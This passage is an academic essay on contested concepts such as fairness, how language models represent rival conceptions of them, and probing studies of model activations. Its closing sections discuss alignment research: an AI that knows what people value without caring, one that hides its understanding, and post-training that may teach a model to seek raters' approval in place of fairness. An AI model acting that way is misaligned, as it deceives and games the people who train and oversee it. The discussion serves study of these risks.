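The first five conditions define a contested concept. Gallie added the last two to exclude cases in which people are merely confused. If one team tried to bowl fast and another tried to bowl straight, they might only imagine that they were competing. They are actually competing because both learned from the same earlier team, whose play everyone accepts as the way to play the game. The earlier team's play can't settle the argument, because it had speed, direction and spin, and people weigh these differently.

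Some of Gallie's judgments are open to dispute. He doubts that competitive elections are essential to democracy everywhere, since a government could respond to public opinion without them. Many people would reply that a government nobody can remove is not democratic, however responsive it is. They would be defending a different ranking of democracy's parts, as his account predicts.

### One concept and several conceptions

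In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) distinguishes the concept of justice from conceptions of justice. People with different conceptions can agree on the concept, which is that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. Their conceptions differ on which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin applied the distinction to fairness in a 1972 article in The New York Review of Books. Suppose a father tells his children not to treat others unfairly. He has examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he never thought of. If a child later convinces him that something he considered fair was unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it all along. He was appealing to the concept of fairness. If he had told them to settle hard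 cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian ethics, he would have given them a particular conception of it.

According to Dworkin, a group has a concept of unfairness if its members agree on many standard cases and use them to test more controversial ones. The members have different conceptions of unfairness if they explain the standard cases with different principles and therefore disagree about the controversial ones.

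Contested concepts differ from ambiguous words. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a business, so someone who says the bank is steep doesn't contradict someone who says the bank closes at five. Contested concepts also differ from ordinary vague ones. People may be unsure whether a man of 180 centimetres is tall, but a ride operator can set a limit of 183 centimetres without taking a position on what tallness is. An employer who announces that fair pay means pay by the hour, however, has taken a position on fairness, and employees can object that the rule itself is unfair.

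Gallie says in a footnote that contested concepts are at first ambiguous and always vague, but he uses both words narrowly. The concepts are ambiguous in that people who apply them may have different descriptions of the achievement in mind, and vague in that one proper use is no sure guide to how the same person will use the concept next time. Dworkin makes a related point about the ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" in the US Constitution. He argues that a longer clause listing forbidden punishments would replace the concept of cruelty with one conception of it rather than express the concept more precisely.

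### Three ways to divide the pay

Suppose three people together earn $1,200 for a job. Ana worked 30 hours and lives alone. Ben worked 20 hours and supports one child, and Cleo worked 10 hours and supports two. The table shows what each would receive if they divided the money equally, by effort (hours worked), or by need (household size).

| | Equal shares | Effort | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $400 | $600 | $200 |
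| Ben | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Cleo | $400 | $200 | $600 |

People who prefer different columns still agree on a lot. They would all call it unfair to pay Ben nothing because the manager dislikes his accent. They also agree that the question is how to divide the benefits of working together, so a defender of equal shares has to explain why Ana's 30 hours shouldn't decide the matter, rather than dismiss them as off topic.

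A conception includes the reasons behind a formula, and those reasons can affect how someone judges a new case. Suppose Ben falls ill and works only 10 hours, while the total pay stays the same. Dividing the money by hours worked now gives Ana $720 and the other two $240 each. But someone who values effort because they think people deserve credit for what they choose to do might still count the hours Ben missed, since he didn't choose to be ill. Knowing why this person chose the effort column helps predict what they will say.

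Gallie thinks social justice has two main conceptions, one that rewards merit and one that provides a decent life for everyone who cooperates. He links them to liberal and socialist morality but thinks any serious moral outlook contains both. Parents, for example, sometimes encourage children to show what they can do and at other times to pitch in for the family. The same person may use different conceptions of fairness at work and at home, so a model can't simply assign one to each political party.

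### What a model would need

The account of having a concept that is based on sorting fits contested concepts worst of the three, because people who contest a concept disagree about how to sort cases. A model that labelled every wage as fair or unfair would only be applying one side's view of fairness. The discussion so far suggests three abilities to look for instead.

The model would have to distinguish the rival conceptions. Given a page by someone who divided an inheritance according to which heirs were struggling, it should predict that the writer would favour Cleo, but if the writer had instead left more to the daughter who had run the family shop, it should predict Ana.

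It would also have to apply each conception consistently to cases it hasn't seen, such as Ben's illness. A stored list of each political side's positions on taxes, strikes and welfare could distinguish the two sides, but it wouldn't help with an unfamiliar case.

Finally, the model would have to treat the conceptions as rivals about one thing. A model that filed them as separate meanings of "fair" could pass the other two tests and still miss the dispute. The word happens to provide a good comparison, because a fair is also an event with rides and stalls. If one person says "the fair was ruined by rain" and the other starts talking about wages, the likely next step is to clear up a misunderstanding. If one says "fair pay means pay by the hour" and the other says "that isn't fair to parents", the likely next step is an argument. Researchers could measure this in a base model as

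log P(a reason against the speaker) − log P(a request to explain the word)

averaged over many matched continuations. The value should be high for rival conceptions of fair pay and low when the two people are using "fair" in unrelated senses.

### Why one vector blends the conceptions

A static embedding has a single vector for "fair". Suppose half of a collection of text comes from people who link fairness to effort, and half from people who link it to need. In the first half, "fair" appears near "earned" three times as often as chance predicts, and near "needs" as often as chance predicts. In the second half, these figures are reversed. If both halves are the same size and use each word equally often, then in the whole collection "fair" appears near "earned" and near "needs" twice as often as chance predicts, so its PMI with each is log 2, or 0.69.

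A society in which everyone gives equal weight to effort and need could produce the same two figures. So the vector for "fair" would show that fairness is related to both, but not that people who stress one often reject the other. Similarly, averaging the effort and need columns in the pay example gives everyone $400, which looks like agreement on equal shares even though neither side wants them.

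Other entries in the co-occurrence table might reveal the split between conceptions of fairness, for instance if "earned" and "needs" seldom appear together. But "fair" would still have the same vector in every text. Separate vectors would require sorting the texts by conception, which is harder than sorting them by party because writers rarely say which conception they hold.

### How values relate to one another

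Another approach is to study how a model arranges many values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz placed ten broad values on a circle. Neighbours such as power and achievement tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as power and concern for all people, tend to conflict. A similar circle in a model's activations would not be evidence that the model had learned more than co-occurrence. Word counts could produce the circle, as they produce the circle of seasons, if texts that praise one value also tend to praise its neighbours.

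Hu and colleagues' four political directions each contrast two values, such as economic equality and markets, or liberty and authority. The researchers computed them from about 10,000 left-leaning and right-leaning statements, which they made by combining each pair of values with suitable topics from a set of 17. In eight open models, the directions also predicted the political leaning of statements unlike these.

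Such directions can separate a concern for equality from a concern for markets, but they are less informative about how a model handles the concept of equality, which is also contested. Equality could mean the same pay for everyone or the same chance to compete for the better-paid job, and supporters of either meaning would be on the same side of the equality–markets pair. Statements about equality also use different words from statements about markets, so averaged static embeddings might also separate many of them.

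### Agreement on lying, disagreement on guns

Dworkin's account implies that speakers who have the same concept but different conceptions of it should agree on standard cases and disagree on controversial ones. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee found such a pattern in the same eight post-trained models they used in their experiment with semantic axes, which showed that political instructions change how models relate concepts.

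Researchers wrote 8,000 short descriptions of actions, in matched pairs that few people would dispute. In one pair, the speaker either truthfully tells a supervisor they are too sick to work or lies about being sick to avoid a shift. The researchers also collected 9,192 uncontroversial true and false statements, including one that calls *2001: A Space Odyssey* a science fiction film and another that calls it a romantic comedy. They trained classifiers on the model's activations just before it replied to prompts that contained no political instructions.

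The classifiers for Llama 3.1 8B were of three kinds. The first was an ordinary linear probe, the second used eight directions from a sparse autoencoder, and the third used only the model's own vectors for chosen words. For morality, these words included "moral", "just" and "fair" at one end and "immoral", "unjust" and "unfair" at the other. The third classifier is the most relevant here because it measures where an action lies in relation to words like "fair" and can't pick up just any difference between the two sets of actions.

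The classifiers were right 94% to 99% of the time about truth and about 99% of the time about morality on undisputed cases left out of training. Accuracy stayed high under both the liberal and the conservative instruction, except that the accuracy of the truth classifier based on the sparse autoencoder fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative instruction.

The researchers then applied the same classifiers, unchanged, to 300 disputed actions on 30 topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labor unions. For actions that conservatives typically defend, the median probability of "acceptable" ranged across classifiers from 3% to 21% under the liberal instruction and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one. With no instruction, the classifiers rated nearly all the actions that liberals typically defend as acceptable, but the scores for these actions fell under the conservative instruction.

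As with the stories about Noor, a linear classifier on averaged static embeddings couldn't produce this result, because changing the instruction would move all of its scores in the same direction. In the model, the change raised one group of scores and lowered the other, so the activations must combine the instruction with the action. In all eight models, the gap between the two instructions was close to zero in the early layers and appeared by about 40% to 50% of the way through the network.

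The model's judgment about lying to a supervisor stays the same whether it is instructed to speak as a liberal or a conservative, while its judgment about guns changes, as Dworkin's account would lead one to expect. But a simpler explanation is that the direction represents whether the current speaker would approve. Liberals and conservatives both approve of honesty about sick leave, so the instruction makes no difference there. For gun ownership, the model needs only to associate it with the party that defends it. The disputed topics were well known, and another language model, GPT-5-mini, had supplied the expectations about which side would defend each action. A memorised list of party positions could therefore explain the results without any principle that connects guns to labor unions.

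The researchers applied the classifiers of truth to 360 disputed claims, on topics such as election fraud and climate change. With no instruction, the classifiers rated as true most of the claims that liberals endorse. Under the conservative instruction, the median probability that all three classifiers gave these claims fell well below 50%. People who disagree about whether massive fraud took place in an election usually mean the same thing by "true" but disagree about what happened. If the same split appears when only the facts are in dispute, the split over morality isn't by itself a sign that the model has rival conceptions of morality.

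The results for truth were also less regular, and the conservative instruction did not reverse every liberal verdict. Many claims that conservatives endorse still scored as untrue under that instruction, and the model rarely denied climate change when it answered as a conservative. In Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, the linear probe's scores for conservative claims moved in the wrong direction.

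### Representations that flip during a conversation

Explicit instructions aren't necessary for such changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied the post-trained model Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions and had the model read each one with both possible answers. A probe on the activation at "Yes" or "No" gave each answer a score φ for how factual it was. They then added up the differences

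margin = Σ [φ(question, right answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)]

A positive margin means that the right answers score as more factual overall, and a negative one means that the wrong answers do.

The researchers first tested the probes on a conversation in which a user announces that it is "opposite day", followed by two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative for both the factuality probe and a probe for whether an answer was ethical. The factuality probe may therefore have detected the expected answer, which is usually also the true one. To correct for this, the researchers trained new factuality probes on examples both with and without the opposite-day conversation.

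The new probes still reversed in longer conversations, but only on the topic of the conversation. The researchers replayed one conversation about whether the model is conscious and another in which it comes to describe itself as a god while discussing chakras, supposed centres of spiritual energy in the body. General questions, such as whether sound can travel through empty space, kept a positive margin. Questions about consciousness and chakras ended with negative ones. The model's answers changed too:

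| Questions about | Right with no conversation | Right after a conversation on consciousness or chakras |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% after either |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% |
| Chakras | 78% | 0% |

In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. The margin moved back and forth as the model took each side. It moved much less after the model told a science fiction story about a conscious language model, and hardly at all after a story about a civilization inside the sun. A story about a conscious model presumably shares much of its vocabulary with a conversation on the subject, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the reversals. They seem to depend on whether the conversation has the model speak from a particular position.

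Lampinen and colleagues interpret the changes as role-play rather than changes in what the model believes. The changes were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and a 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The researchers tested only a few conversations, and they measured activations after the answer had appeared, so they couldn't check whether the answer depended on those activations.

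### Grasping the dispute or speaking for a side

The two studies are compatible with two descriptions of these models. A model may represent the dispute over what is fair, including what each side would say, and speak for whichever side the prompt calls for. Or it may represent only the evaluations that fit the current speaker, without representing that there is a dispute.

The argument about consciousness somewhat supports the first description. To write each side's next line, a model has to respond to what the other side just said, so it can't discard the opposing view. However, it could do this by looking up earlier lines of the conversation, without representing the two views as rival answers to a single question.

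With no political instruction, the classifiers rated most liberal stances as true or acceptable and didn't put disputed cases near the middle. This is fairly weak evidence that the model doesn't recognise the dispute, since a person can take a side and know that others disagree. The classifiers also had only two labels to choose from, so a model could represent a case as disputed without this showing in their ratings.

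A better experiment would test whether a model's activations, while it answers as a conservative, also contain what a liberal would say about the same case. In a similar experiment on belief, Zhu and colleagues found that a model's activations carried both a character's view of a story and the view of a reader who knew everything. If both verdicts on the pay example were present, researchers could change one and see whether the model's predictions about that side's arguments also changed.

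Researchers could also train a probe to separate disputed cases from settled ones. The probe might simply detect words such as "abortion", which often appear in disputes. A fair comparison would therefore include settled statements about abortion law, such as the date of a court ruling, and disputes over matters that seldom make the news, such as how three people should divide $1,200.

Base models would be best for these tests, because the main results of both studies come from post-trained models. A test could give a base model a page by someone who never uses the word "fair" and have it continue with that person's opinion of Ben's sick days.

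### Knowing what people value and being guided by it

Even a model that passed all these tests might not act fairly, because it could know what people consider fair without acting on it. A con artist, for example, has to know what the victims consider fair to win their trust.

The difference between knowing and caring is central to a long-running argument about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), have argued that it is very hard to build a powerful AI that does what people want. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a wish to get your mother out of a burning building. A machine that took the wish literally might throw her out, because the wish covered her distance from the building but not her health. People care about too many such things to list them all easily.

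Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, distinguishes understanding human values from specifying them and from caring about them. An AI might understand the values without revealing what it knows, whereas specifying them requires a function that people can consult to learn how good an outcome is. Barnett argues that GPT-4 came close to providing this function, because anyone could describe an outcome and get a judgment about as sensible as an ordinary person's. If so, specifying human values turned out to be easier than MIRI's writers had suggested. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected AI not to understand them.

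Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought that getting something into an AI's predictions is very different from getting it into the AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values matters because it means there is more to get right in the second task. Bensinger compared Barnett's function to a program that phones a random person and asks what is good. Such a program is short and may give sensible answers, but having one doesn't provide a way to make a powerful AI act on them.

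Bensinger's comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a source of sound judgments is enough, but a weaker one to Barnett's narrower claim that people once lacked such a source in a form a computer could use. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. They disagree with Barnett partly about what MIRI used to say and partly about how much that ability helps.

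Barnett's standard of an ordinary person's judgment is harder to apply to contested concepts. Almost everyone agrees about the mother in the burning building, and the classifiers suggest that models' evaluations are stable in cases of that kind. But ordinary people disagree about what is fair for Ana, Ben and Cleo, and averaging their judgments produces a division that many of them would reject. A function that returns one number for each outcome has to favour some conception of fairness, even if nobody chose it deliberately, when people may have wanted to appeal to what Dworkin calls the concept.

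Pretraining could still affect what a model comes to care about. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that an AI can know what honesty means without being motivated by it. But current models learn such concepts early, which makes the concepts more likely to shape their motives too. Early humans, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them care about it. By the time people understood evolution, they already had other motives, and they went on using contraceptives.

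Pretraining supplies many concepts at once, so it is difficult to tell which of them post-training has reinforced. Suppose the people who rate a model's answers during post-training all favour pay by the hour, and they reward the model for recommending that Ana get $600. The model may have learned to aim for fairness, understood as a return for effort, but the reward is equally consistent with its having learned to aim for the raters' approval. To distinguish the two, researchers would need cases in which the raters are likely to approve of something unfair by their own standard, such as a larger share for themselves than their hours would justify.
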